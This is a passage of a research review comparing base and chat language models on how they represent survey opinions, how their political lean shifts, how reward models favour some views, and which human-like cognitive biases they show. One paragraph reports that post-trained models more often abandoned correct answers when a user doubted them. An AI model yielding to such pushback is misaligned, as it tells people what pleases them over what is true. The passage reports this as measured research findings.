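Meister and colleagues measured how much the readout matters when the aim is to predict a population's answers. Their score is the total variation distance between the human distribution p and the model's distribution q:

distance = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|

If 60% of people agree with the trust item, option probabilities of 80% agree and 20% disagree are 0.20 away from the human distribution, and a stated distribution of 45% agree and 55% disagree is 0.15 away. The tests covered American political opinions, international attitudes and interest in 235 books. The table gives average distances for two of the five chat models.

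| Readout | GPT-4 | Llama 3 70B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Stated distribution | 0.229 | 0.244 |
| String of 30 simulated answers | 0.278 | 0.328 |
| Option probabilities | 0.550 | 0.495 |
| Option probabilities after temperature adjustment | 0.273 | 0.469 |

Giving every option the same probability scores 0.363, and both models' unadjusted option probabilities did worse. Changing the temperature halved GPT-4's error, which suggests that most of it came from putting too much probability on too few options. The change hardly helped Llama, so this problem alone does not explain Llama's error. The stated distributions were good only by comparison. On the two datasets for which Meister and colleagues also had crowd workers guess, GPT-4's error was 0.204 and the workers' was 0.250, but people are known to be poor at guessing what political opponents think.

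Meister and colleagues tested no base models, but their results show how the method of measuring answers could determine the outcome of a comparison between a base model and its chat version. Option probabilities put the chat model at a disadvantage if post-training has concentrated them on fewer options. Letting the chat model state a distribution removes that disadvantage, but if the base model is still measured by its option probabilities, the study compares the chat model's description of people with the base model's own tendency to answer. Using option probabilities for both models and reporting the stated distribution as a separate result avoids mixing the two measures. A base model may need worked examples before it can state a distribution.

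### Sensitivity to paraphrase

Even a single shared prompt may represent one model better than the other. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, gave Llama 2 7B and its chat version 1,000 questions from each of two factual datasets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, in several paraphrases. "Who was the British Prime Minister after Arthur Balfour?", for instance, could become "Who succeeded Arthur Balfour as Prime Minister of Britain?". They collected 12 answers per question, converted their meanings into numerical form and divided the variance in two:

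total variance = variance within paraphrases + variance between paraphrases

The share of variation in answers that lies between paraphrases measures sensitivity to wording. With two paraphrases and six answers to each, the share on TriviaQA was 34.0% for the base model and 38.0% for the chat model. On Natural Questions it was 25.5% for the base model and 32.1% for the chat model. A model whose answers didn't depend on wording would still score about 16.7% in this setup, because small samples differ by chance. The chat model scored higher in every setting, but with six paraphrases and two answers to each, the difference on TriviaQA was only 0.7 percentage points (52.8% for the base model and 53.5% for the chat model).

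Cox and colleagues suggest that post-training may make a model overfit to particular wordings, but sharpening could produce the same pattern. Suppose a base model gives an answer 60% of the time under one paraphrase and 40% under another. The variance is 0.24 within paraphrases and 0.01 between them, so differences between paraphrases account for 4% of the total. Squaring and rescaling the probabilities changes them to 69% and 31%, which raises that share to 15% even though the same operation was applied to both paraphrases. Cox and colleagues also tested only one pair of base and chat models, and they do not report whether they used the chat model's template.

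Under either explanation, a single wording is a less reliable sample of the chat model than of the base model. When the 12 TriviaQA answers came from six paraphrases instead of one, their spread better predicted which of the chat model's answers were wrong, with the score rising from 79.2 to 83.6 on a scale where 50 is chance. The base model's score hardly changed, from 87.5 to 88.1. Using several paraphrases for both models therefore removes a source of error that mainly affects the chat model.

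### Which models form a true pair

The base and chat models in a true pair can come from different developers. Meta made both Llama 3.1 8B and its Instruct version, and the Allen Institute for AI made Tülu 3 8B from the same base, so a difference between the two chat models reflects their post-training. Yao and colleagues used both, along with Qwen2.5, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 7B.

Tülu and OLMo also come with their intermediate checkpoints, which show that comparing one pair of models may reveal little about post-training in general. After each model answered correctly, Yao and colleagues replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". The base models they could test mostly kept their answers, and every post-trained model changed its answer more often than its base. In the Tülu family, the rate of changed answers was highest after instruction tuning and fell after DPO, whereas in OLMo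 2 it rose at every stage.

The base versions of the largest recent chat models are usually not public. Marks and colleagues could compare Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its base because they work at Anthropic, but outside researchers cannot repeat that test. Results from open models may not carry over to much larger ones, although some patterns hold across the sizes available. In Yao and colleagues' study, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model had a smaller lead than the 8-billion-parameter chat model, both in plain text (3.5 against 5.0) and in the template (2.1 against 5.9).

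Similar names can also lead researchers to mistake two models for a base model and its instruction-tuned version. Early studies often compared davinci, the original GPT-3 base model, with the instruction-tuned text-davinci-002. According to OpenAI's documentation at the time, text-davinci-002 was based on code-davinci-002, a newer model trained on code as well as text. A difference between davinci and text-davinci-002 may therefore come from pretraining rather than instruction tuning, and code-davinci-002 would have been the right base model to use.

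## Shifts in measured opinions

Studies that compare the political and social opinions of base and chat models usually find that chat models lean further left and vary less in their answers. The first change is a shift in the average answer, for example from "neither agree nor disagree" to "agree", and the second is a narrower spread around that average. The most widely used score combines the two, so a change in the score can come from either.

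### How OpinionQA compares a model with the public

OpinionQA is the set of American poll questions that Santurkar and colleagues assembled from 15 surveys by the Pew Research Center, with the answers of 60 demographic groups. To compare a model's option probabilities with people's answers, they number a question's options in order from 1 to N and compute the Wasserstein distance. This is the least movement, counted as probability times steps along the scale, that turns one distribution into the other. They then rescale the distance and average over questions:

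representativeness = average of [1 − distance / (N − 1)]

The score ranges from 0, when the two distributions sit entirely at opposite ends of the scale, to 1, when they are identical. The invented figures below illustrate the score for a five-point item.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average answer | Representativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10% | 20% | 40% | 20% | 10% | 3.0 | |
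| Narrow model | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 3.0 | 0.80 |
| Moved model | 0% | 10% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 3.8 | 0.80 |
| Even model | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 3.0 | 0.90 |

Two models can get the same representativeness score when one matches people's average opinion but shows no disagreement, and the other shows almost as much disagreement as people do but has the wrong average. A model that ignores the question and spreads its probability evenly across the options can score higher than both. So a fall in representativeness after post-training does not establish that the model's opinions changed. A high score for a base model is equally weak evidence that it has learned public opinion, because base models' answers are spread almost evenly across the options once label bias is averaged out.

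### Base and feedback-tuned models in 2023

Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They classed four as base models: OpenAI's ada and davinci, and AI21 Labs' j1-grande and j1-jumbo. The companies had tuned the other five on human feedback. Each of the 60 demographic groups in the study was closer in its opinions to the American public as a whole than any of the models was.

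The base models' answers came closest to those of moderates, Protestants, Roman Catholics and people with lower incomes. The answers of OpenAI's tuned models came closest to those of liberals and of people who were well educated, well paid and not religious. No model closely matched people over 65, widowed people or frequent churchgoers.

None of these comparisons is known to be between a base model and a tuned version of that same model. Davinci is not the base of text-davinci-002, and a shared name is weak evidence that the other OpenAI models are pairs (see the previous section). The apparent pair from AI21, j1-grande and j1-grande-v2-beta, is uncertain because Santurkar and colleagues name j1-grande as a model that might already have been instruction-tuned. The table shows representativeness for both AI21 models, OpenAI's original base model, and OpenAI's most heavily tuned model.

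| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 | Difference | j1-grande | j1-grande-v2-beta | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 | 0.805 | 0.778 | −0.027 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 | −0.090 | 0.800 | 0.780 | −0.020 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 | 0.810 | 0.804 | −0.006 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 | 0.786 | 0.788 | +0.002 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | −0.057 | 0.780 | 0.782 | +0.002 |

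OpenAI's tuned model, text-davinci-003, matched every group worse than davinci did. Narrowing would produce a loss across all groups, and text-davinci-003 typically gave more than 0.99 of the probability to a single option. The loss was about twice as large for very conservative people as for liberals, which suggests that the average answer moved as well. AI21's tuned model still matched moderates best, as the base models did, but its small changes followed the same political order, with almost no general loss.

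Instruction tuning can reduce a model's match with some groups more than others without shifting its average answer, because groups differ in how much their members disagree. A model that always picks one option fits an evenly divided group worst. The match with people earning under $30,000 was 0.109 lower in text-davinci-003 than in davinci, while the match with those earning $100,000 or more was 0.069 lower. Lower-income Americans gave more evenly spread answers, so part of that difference could come from text-davinci-003 concentrating its answers on fewer options.

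In a second, more direct test, Santurkar and colleagues used temperature to sharpen each political group's answers until the most common answer dominated, then compared the models with both the real and the sharpened versions. The answers of text-davinci-003 resembled the sharpened answers of liberals and moderates. For instance, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%, which no group of real Democrats would. The model therefore ranked the options much as liberals and moderates did, but showed almost none of the disagreement within each group. On religion, however, its answers were closest to those of conservatives.

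The groups whose opinions OpenAI's tuned models matched resemble the people who rated answers for InstructGPT. Those raters were mostly young and college-educated, and almost none were over 65. Santurkar and colleagues do not name the raters as the cause, because OpenAI has not published who rated answers for its commercial models.

Perez and colleagues (2022) had language models write the contentious test questions. According to Santurkar and colleagues, that study also found that models trained on human feedback often take left-leaning, pro-environmental positions. Its method compares a model with the dominant view of each political side, so it can detect a shift in the average opinion but gives little information about how much disagreement is left.

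### Political tests and incoherent answers

Political orientation tests, such as the Political Compass, use a person's answers to a list of statements to place them on a left–right scale. Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, gave 11 of these tests to 24 chat models and to five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families. Each model took each test ten times. GPT-3.5 matched each reply to one of the permitted answers. If it found no match, the program repeated the question, up to ten times.

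| | Chat models | Base models |
|---|---|---|
| Replies with no usable answer | 11% | 42% |
| Agreement between GPT-3.5 and a human reader | 93% | 56% |
| Median variation between repeats of a test | 6.7% | 18.3% |
| Usual result | Left of centre | Near the centre |

On average, the chat models scored left of centre on every test except the Nolan Test, which rated most of them as moderate. The base models scored near the centre, but their results were mostly indistinguishable from those Rozado got by choosing answers at random.

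An average near the centre can come from moderate answers or from extreme answers that cancel out. Suppose that a test scores each answer from −10 for the far left to +10 for the far right. Someone with moderate views gives answers between −2 and +2, which average about 0. A respondent who answers at random gives −10 as often as +10 and also averages about 0, but may support a tax rise in one item and reject the same rise a few items later. Calling this respondent moderate would attribute to it a position that none of its answers express. Rozado draws this distinction and places the base models with the respondents whose answers cancel out.

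Partial incoherence also distorts comparisons. If 60% of a base model's answers reflect a lean of −4 and the rest are random, the model's average score is 0.6 × (−4) = −2.4. If post-training then only makes every answer coherent, the score moves to −4, which looks like a shift to the left. The variation between repeated tests does not show how coherent the base models were, because Rozado divides it by the average score, which inflates it when that average is close to zero. A better check would be to compare a model's answers across items about the same policy.

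Tests with fixed answers are not the only option. Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, repeated the comparison with 20 chat models and six base models and added three measures that use free text:

- whether the model's two-word phrases occur more often in the speeches of Democrats or of Republicans in Congress
- whether its policy recommendations on 27 topics are left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning
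- how favourably it writes about 290 politicians, judges and journalists from each side

In a check on a million news articles, the phrase measure correlated at 0.80 with independent ratings of the outlets' political bias.

The base models again scored near the centre on the orientation tests, even though Rozado now gave them worked examples of neutral questions and answers. They leaned mildly left on the three free-text measures. The chat models leaned left on all four measures, and every base model had a lower combined bias score than the least biased chat model. Rozado warns that the difference could still be an artefact, since incoherent text weakens any measured lean. He also compares the base models as a group with the chat models as a group, instead of matching each chat model with its own base.

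If base models do lean slightly left, sharpening alone could move the average further left, even if no judge had rewarded a political view.

### Instruction tuning, preference training and stance

Supervised training can give a model almost any political lean. In a 2024 study, Rozado fine-tuned one version of GPT-3.5 on about 34,000 left-leaning passages and another on about 32,000 right-leaning ones. Each version scored on the intended side in political orientation tests. Ordinary post-training data isn't chosen to produce a political lean, so the experiment does not show which stage of training gives chat models their usual one.

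Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, traced the change by post-training models themselves and saving them at intervals, so every comparison is between versions of the same model. They started with four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They tuned these on either WildChat's ChatGPT conversations or Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks and answers. They then applied one of three preference-training methods: PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF; DPO; or SimPO, a relative of DPO that doesn't use the starting model as a reference.

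The test covered 11 topics with 550 questions, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" At each checkpoint the model wrote five answers to every question, and GPT-4o estimated how likely each answer was to support the topic, oppose it or stay neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these judgements and agreed with 92%.

On immigration, tuning Llama 3 3B on WildChat raised the neutral share of its answers by 0.38, and the share was close to its peak after 9% of the training steps. Tuning the same model on Alpaca raised the neutral share by only 0.01 and the supportive share by 0.15. Of the related examples that Bhatia and colleagues sampled, 72.3% were neutral in WildChat and 67% were supportive in Alpaca. Instruction tuning should therefore move a model's answers towards the proportions in its training examples, even if nobody chose those proportions for political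 reasons.

Alpaca adds supportive answers, which move the average. The other dataset adds neutral answers, which narrow the spread but move the average only if they replace answers on one side more than the other. The three labels did not include one for incoherent replies, so GPT-4o had to assign a stance even to a base model's nonsense. Part of the early change may therefore be the model learning to answer at all.

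Bhatia and colleagues describe the effect of preference training as minimal, but their figures are less clear-cut. The table shows the change in each stance after training on UltraFeedback, a widely used set of preference comparisons. The last column shows how far the average moved, with support scored as +1 and opposition as −1.

| Topic | Method | Support | Neutral | Oppose | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
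| Abortion | PPO | +0.05 | −0.05 | +0.01 | +0.04 |
| Abortion | DPO | +0.07 | −0.13 | +0.06 | +0.01 |
| Abortion | SimPO | +0.11 | −0.10 | 0.00 | +0.11 |
| Immigration | PPO | +0.11 | −0.10 | 0.00 | +0.11 |
| Immigration | DPO | +0.02 | −0.12 | +0.10 | −0.08 |
| Immigration | SimPO | +0.18 | −0.17 | −0.01 | +0.19 |
| Climate change | PPO | +0.20 | −0.18 | −0.01 | +0.21 |
| Climate change | DPO | +0.01 | −0.10 | +0.10 | −0.09 |
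| Climate change | SimPO | +0.27 | −0.24 | −0.03 | +0.30 |

Neutral answers became rarer in all nine cases. With DPO on abortion, support and opposition replaced the lost neutral answers almost equally, so the spread widened but the average did not change. With SimPO on climate change, support replaced nearly all of the lost neutral answers. A change of 0.27 is hard to call minimal compared with the 0.38 from instruction tuning on WildChat. It is safer to conclude that instruction tuning made the larger change and that the effects of preference training varied in size and direction.

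Bhatia and colleagues attribute the weaker effect to the preference data. The preferred and rejected answers in UltraFeedback mostly take the same stance and differ in tone, length or style, so they provide little training signal about opinions. To test this explanation, they had a chat model write one supporting and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts, and then always marked the same side as preferred.

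Using DPO to train Llama 3 3B to prefer answers that support immigration moved its stance by 0.53 towards support. Training it to prefer opposing answers moved it only part of the way towards opposition, because few of its answers opposed immigration to begin with. The ratio formula for preference training predicts this kind of dependence on the starting answers, since the reward multiplies their odds. SimPO moved the stance by 0.15 towards support, and PPO barely moved it in either direction, though a weaker KL penalty allowed PPO to make larger changes.

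The 2026 comparison of Olmo 3 checkpoints, covered earlier, also found the largest change at instruction tuning. It measured only diversity, so it is evidence of narrowing but does not show whether the average stance changed.

### The opinions that reward models favour

A reward model can score political statements unequally even if its preference data doesn't discuss politics. For *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning on the same topic. Three public reward models, all trained on human preferences, gave the left-leaning statements a higher average score. The gap was larger in larger models, but the models also differed in their training data.

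Preference data reflects helpfulness, politeness and accuracy together, so Fulay and colleagues tried to isolate accuracy. They trained new reward models of three sizes on four sets of true and false statements, covering science, facts from Wikipedia, common misconceptions and everyday knowledge. Before training, they removed examples with political content, which made up about 2% of one set and under 1% of the others. In 11 of the 12 combinations of size and dataset, the reward model still scored left-leaning statements higher than right-leaning ones.

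The lean may come from wording. If false statements and right-leaning statements both contained "not" more often, for example, a model could learn to penalise the word. A simple model given only short word sequences reproduced the lean on the everyday facts but showed no clear relation to it on the other three datasets, so the cause is unknown for most of the data. The lean was strongest on topics such as climate, energy and labour unions, but on taxation both kinds of reward model scored the right-leaning statement higher.

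Even a small reward advantage can have a large effect in training when β is low. But this test used standalone statements, whereas preference training scores replies to users. A chat model that rarely takes sides would seldom produce the partisan sentences that could earn the extra reward.

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) reports a result that seems to conflict with this one. Elle had seven reward models score every answer option for the questions in OpinionQA, then turned the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. The resulting distributions best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education, and people earning under $30,000 also ranked high. The ranking of groups was fairly consistent across the models, with an average correlation of 0.67. Two of the reward models, UltraRM and one from the OpenAssistant project, appear in both studies.

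Differences in measurement may explain much of the conflict. Fulay and colleagues test which of two statements a reward model scores higher, so their result shows only the direction of its preference. Elle uses a form of the representativeness score, which also depends on the spread of the distribution. If a reward model gives similar scores to every option, the softmax makes the distribution nearly even, which matches the most divided groups best. The same may have happened with lower-income Americans and the base models of 2023.

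The softmax over rewards leaves out the starting probabilities and β, so it differs from the distribution that a trained chat model would produce. With β at 0.1, every difference in reward would count ten times as much as in Elle's calculation. A reward model can look close to one group's views by this score and still push a chat model towards another group's answers.

### Training on survey answers

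Post-training can also directly train a model to match public opinion. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, built SubPOP, a collection of 3,362 survey questions with the answers of 22 American groups, defined by traits such as region, religion and party. They fine-tuned models on prompts containing a group and a question, minimising the forward KL divergence to bring the probability of each answer option closer to the percentage of the group that chose it.

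Four base models were tested on OpinionQA questions from polls outside the training data, and on the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs. The figures are Wasserstein distances from the groups' answers, so lower is better.

| Source of the prediction | OpinionQA, prompt only | OpinionQA, trained | General Social Survey, prompt only | General Social Survey, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
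| Llama 2 7B | 0.173 | 0.106 | 0.206 | 0.121 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.170 | 0.102 | 0.196 | 0.113 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.153 | 0.096 | 0.187 | 0.115 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.138 | 0.094 | 0.160 | 0.096 |
| Equal probability for every option | 0.178 | | 0.208 | |
| A fresh sample of the same people | 0.031 | | 0.033 | |

Without fine-tuning, Llama 2 7B predicted the groups' answers hardly better than assigning equal probability to every option would. Suh and colleagues report that fine-tuning improved predictions on OpinionQA by 32 to 46%, although the averages in their table give 32 to 40%. Even the best fine-tuned model was about three times as far from the groups' answers as a new sample of people from the same groups would be.

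The study compares only one base model with its own chat version. When both were given only the prompt, Llama 2 7B Chat predicted the survey responses worse than Llama 2 7B because it put a high probability on one token, such as "A". This error reflects overly concentrated probabilities and some preference for a label, so it doesn't show which opinions the chat model favours. After training on the survey data, the chat model's probabilities were more evenly distributed.

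Aiming for the majority answer does not produce the right distribution of answers. An earlier method, Modular Pluralism, combines several fine-tuned models with a chat model that gives the final answer. On OpinionQA, it reduced the share of questions with the wrong top answer from 72.7% to 55.6%, but its distance from the human distributions was 0.285, far worse than assigning every answer equal probability. In Suh and colleagues' own training, a version that learned only each group's most common answer also did worse than versions that learned the full percentages.

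The training also taught the model to fit its predictions to the group named in the prompt. With a prompt alone, Llama 2 7B's predictions for one level of education matched people at that level no better than people at other levels. After training, the predictions matched people at the named level best and matched others less well as the gap in education grew, just as real groups are less alike when their education differs more. This held for six levels of education, four of which had not appeared in the training data.

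## Shifts in cognitive biases

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure from logic or from consistent preferences, such as changing a choice because of an irrelevant detail. Researchers can test for one without survey data by comparing a respondent's answers to two versions of the same problem. In several comparisons, chat models showed stronger human-like biases than base models. But a base model can also have a bias score near zero because it ignores the content of the questions. Later experiments suggest that which biases appear depends more on pretraining than on the instruction data.

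### Scoring the certainty effect

People often give up a better gamble for a sure gain, which psychologists call the certainty effect. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, tested language models for it with pairs of choices like this one, adapted from research on people:

| Version | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 20% chance of $4,000 | 25% chance of $3,000 |
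| Treatment | 80% chance of $4,000 | $3,000 for certain |

Option A has the higher expected value in both versions, at $800 against $750 in the control and $3,200 against $3,000 in the treatment. The treatment differs only in multiplying both chances of winning by four. Let u(x) be the value someone places on winning x dollars, with u(0) = 0. Under the standard theory of rational choice, they should choose A in the control if 0.20 u(4000) is greater than 0.25 u(3000). Multiplying both sides by four gives the condition for choosing A in the treatment, so someone who switches from A to B is inconsistent, whatever their attitude to risk.

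B is the target option, the one that the bias should make more popular. The score is

bias score = share choosing the target in the treatment − share choosing it in the control

If a model chooses B in 30% of control items and 80% of treatment items, its score is 0.50. The maximum is 1, and a negative score means that the effect is the opposite of the human one. A model that always takes the safer option correctly scores 0, because its choices are consistent. But a model that chooses at random, or always picks the last option listed, also scores 0 if the researcher varies the order of the options.

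### Base and tuned models in 2023

*Instructed to Bias* also covers the decoy effect, in which adding an option that nobody should choose changes the choice between two others. For example, a shopper comparing a cheap phone with a better, more expensive one becomes more likely to choose the better phone if the shop adds a third that is worse than the better phone and costs even more. A different decoy can make the shopper more likely to choose the cheap phone.

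The remaining test measures belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. For example, "All diamonds are gems, some gems are transparent, so some diamonds are transparent" is invalid because the transparent gems might all be of other kinds, but it looks sound because its conclusion is true. The control arguments are about invented things, so beliefs cannot influence the judgement. Two scores measure how much more often the model is right than in the control when belief points to the correct answer, one for valid arguments with believable conclusions and one for invalid arguments with unbelievable conclusions.

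The table shows the scores for three model families. Davinci, T5 and Mistral are the base models.

| Model | Certainty | Belief, valid arguments | Belief, invalid arguments | Decoy favouring the dearer product | Decoy favouring the cheaper product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| text-davinci-002 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.55 | −0.13 | −0.08 |
| text-davinci-003 | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.65 | −0.02 | 0.08 |
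| T5 | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 | −0.15 |
| Flan-T5 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.39 | −0.18 | 0.20 |
| Mistral | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.05 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.24 | −0.03 |

Scores for the certainty effect and belief bias rose after tuning in every model family. The T5 and Mistral results are better evidence because davinci is not the true base of the two later OpenAI models. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning and RLHF introduce biases or amplify existing ones.

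A base model can get a low decoy score without responding to the content of the options. The target is one of two options in the control and one of three in the treatment. A model that chooses by position alone picks it half the time in the first case and a third of the time in the second, which gives a score of −0.17. Davinci scored −0.15 and −0.17, and it nearly always chose the last option. Its scores near zero on the other tests may also mean that the content of the questions hardly affected its answers. Flan-T5 scored −0.18 for a different reason. It chose the more expensive product almost 100% of the time even without a decoy, so adding one could only draw choices away from that product.

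The researchers also scored base and tuned models differently. For each base model, they took the answer it rated most likely, after correcting for how likely that answer was after the word "Answer:" alone. For tuned models, they scored the generated text. They didn't do this for base models because those tended to continue with more questions when asked to write an answer. In a small check, applying the same correction to the tuned models made little difference to their results. But Mistral-Instruct also had a chat template and an instruction to answer briefly, so part of its difference from Mistral could come from the format.

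A model's measured bias can depend heavily on the prompt's format. The researchers added worked examples of unrelated choices, such as one between a white and a black shirt, to show the models what an answer looks like. The Mistral base model's certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, slightly above Mistral-Instruct's score without examples. Mistral-Instruct's score also rose with examples, so the gap between the two may not have closed, but the base model clearly could show the bias. The other base models' scores stayed low.

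### Repeating the fine-tuning

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) later tried to separate the effects of pretraining, instruction data and chance. Chance enters fine-tuning through the random seed, a number that determines the order of the training examples and the starting values of any newly added weights. Two models trained on the same data with different seeds can behave differently.

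The researchers chose OLMo 7B and T5 11B because both have public training data, and because their biases had changed in different ways after instruction tuning:

| Bias | OLMo, base | OLMo, tuned | T5, base | T5, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Belief, valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Belief, invalid arguments | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

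OLMo's results contradict the simple claim that tuning makes models more biased in the human direction. Its two belief scores moved in opposite directions, which could happen if the tuned model answers "invalid" more often about real things than about invented ones. It would then make more mistakes on valid arguments and fewer on invalid ones. That tendency would be a response to the subject matter, but it differs from the human tendency to accept what one already believes.

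For the main experiment, the researchers tested 32 biases. Thirty came from Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, a benchmark built around decisions that managers might face. One item asks what share of some testing equipment to allocate to a new procedure. The treatment first asks whether the share should be more than 74%, and if this number pulls the answer upwards, the model shows anchoring. With a₁ as the control answer and a₂ as the treatment answer, the score is

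k (a₁ − a₂) / max(a₁, a₂)

where k is 1 or −1, so that a positive score means the human direction. For anchoring, k is −1. If the answer rises from 50% to 70%, the score is 20/70, or about 0.29. Unlike the score for the certainty effect, this one depends on how far an answer moves.

The researchers fine-tuned each base model three times on its original instruction data, changing only the random seed. OLMo's certainty scores were −0.15, −0.02 and 0.16, so the original decrease from 0.00 to −0.13 could easily be due to chance. Its scores for status-quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are, were −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27. Its belief scores on valid arguments were more stable, at −0.14, −0.26 and −0.20.

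Averaging over seeds recovered some of the pattern in the developers' own tuned models. The correlation across biases was 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. The study calls these correlations strong, but they leave most of the variation unexplained. MMLU accuracy hardly changed with the seed, so comparing a base model with a single tuned version can give a reliable result for knowledge but an unreliable one for a particular bias.

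### Swapping the instruction data

To compare the effects of pretraining and instruction data, the researchers then swapped the datasets, a method they call cross-tuning. They trained OLMo on Flan, the collection of tasks used for Flan-T5, and T5 on Tülu 2, the dialogue-based data used for OLMo. They again used three seeds for each combination. Similar scores among models trained on the same instruction data would suggest that this data determines a bias, while similar scores among models with the same base would suggest that pretraining does. The table shows mean scores for four of the biases.

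| Bias | OLMo, Tülu 2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tülu 2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief, valid arguments | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Framing | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |
| Certainty | 0.00 | −0.07 | 0.07 | 0.12 |

Framing is the tendency to answer differently when the same fact is worded differently, for example as a "90% survival rate" or a "10% mortality rate". Changing the base model had a large effect on this bias and on belief in valid arguments, while changing the instruction data had little effect. Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, varied with the instruction data instead. The certainty scores suggest a stronger influence from pretraining, but their differences are small compared with the variation between seeds.

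To judge all 32 biases together, the researchers treated each model's scores as a point in a 32-dimensional space and grouped the points, first by base model and then by instruction data. They rated each grouping with the silhouette score. If a is a model's average distance to the others in its group and b is its average distance to the other group, its silhouette is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

The score is close to 1 when the groups are compact and far apart, and close to 0 when they overlap.

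| Grouping | Silhouette, one score per bias | Silhouette, one score per scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.014 | 0.006 |
| By instruction data | 0.028 | 0.034 |
| By base model | 0.104 | 0.066 |
| Found automatically by an algorithm | 0.104 | 0.052 |

Grouping by base model did better than grouping by instruction data at both levels of detail. It also did as well as or better than a standard algorithm that split the models into two groups without using information about their training. The researchers conclude that pretraining is the main source of cognitive biases. The direction of the result is convincing, but 0.104 is a low score. On average, models with different bases were only 12% further apart than models with the same base, so much variation remains within each group.

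OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture and size, and this design attributes the effects of both to pretraining. A replication partly addresses the problem by using two base models that are closer in size and architecture, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, with three versions of each fine-tuned by outside groups. Grouping these six models by base model scored 0.096, and grouping them by instruction data scored 0.014. This is supporting evidence at best, because six models can form two groups of three in only ten ways, too few for even a perfect grouping to pass the main experiment's significance test.

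The study trained its models less extensively than the originals. It used LoRA, a method that uses less compute and learns a limited set of changes to the weights, and cut the Flan dataset from 15 million examples to 350,000. This could leave more of the base model's pattern in place, although the Llama 2 and Mistral models were fully fine-tuned and showed the same result.

### How tuning can reveal a bias

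The two studies by Itzhak and colleagues can both be right if pretraining sets the pattern of biases and tuning makes it visible. Before tuning, OLMo scored 28.6% on MMLU and T5 scored 23.0%, where random guessing would score about 25%. Models this close to chance on multiple-choice questions can hardly show a consistent bias in how they answer them.

In a hypothetical example, a base model chooses 10% of its answers based on the content of the question and the rest based on the position of the options. When it answers based on content, it chooses the certain $3,000 in 80% of treatment items and the matching option in 30% of control items, a difference of 0.50. The answers based on position add nothing to this difference, so the overall score is 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.05. If tuning raises the share of answers based on content to 90%, the overall score rises to 0.45, although the underlying preference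 has not changed. For another base model with a score of −0.30 on its content-based answers, the same tuning would move the overall score from −0.03 to −0.27.

In this example, tuning reveals a bias. It would amplify the bias if the difference within the content-driven answers also grew, perhaps because the instruction data contained many examples of people choosing guaranteed gains. Observed bias scores cannot distinguish the two cases. A more informative test would measure both models' option probabilities in every option order and check whether the treatment already moves the base model's log-odds in the same direction. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* infers a "latent bias" in the base model by comparing the patterns of tuned models only.

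### Survey wording in Llama 2 pairs

Small changes to a survey question can influence people's answers. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested five such changes on Llama 2 models of three sizes and their chat versions. Every model received the same prompt and gave 50 one-letter answers to each question, sampled at temperature 1. This avoids a weakness of *Instructed to Bias*, which did not read answers from all its models in the same way.

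The changes were:

- suggesting an answer, as in "Wouldn't you agree that…?"
- asking whether to forbid something instead of whether to allow it
- reversing the order of the options
- adding a "don't know" option
- removing the middle option of a scale, or adding one

The table gives the average effect in percentage points. A positive number means the answers shifted in the same direction as people's do, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant effect.

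| Change | Base 7B | Chat 7B | Base 13B | Chat 13B | Base 70B | Chat 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested answer | 1.9* | 1.1 | −11.9* | 1.9 | 7.3* | 11.1* |
| Forbid instead of allow | −60.4* | −7.1 | −55.1* | −7.3 | −42.2* | 4.0 |
| Reversed options | 24.9* | −9.8* | 45.8* | −9.3* | 5.1* | −0.5 |
| "Don't know" added | 4.3* | −1.3 | 4.1* | −0.2 | 2.4* | 1.6* |
| Middle option changed | 1.1 | 20.1* | −3.5* | 21.3* | 12.2* | 26.5* |

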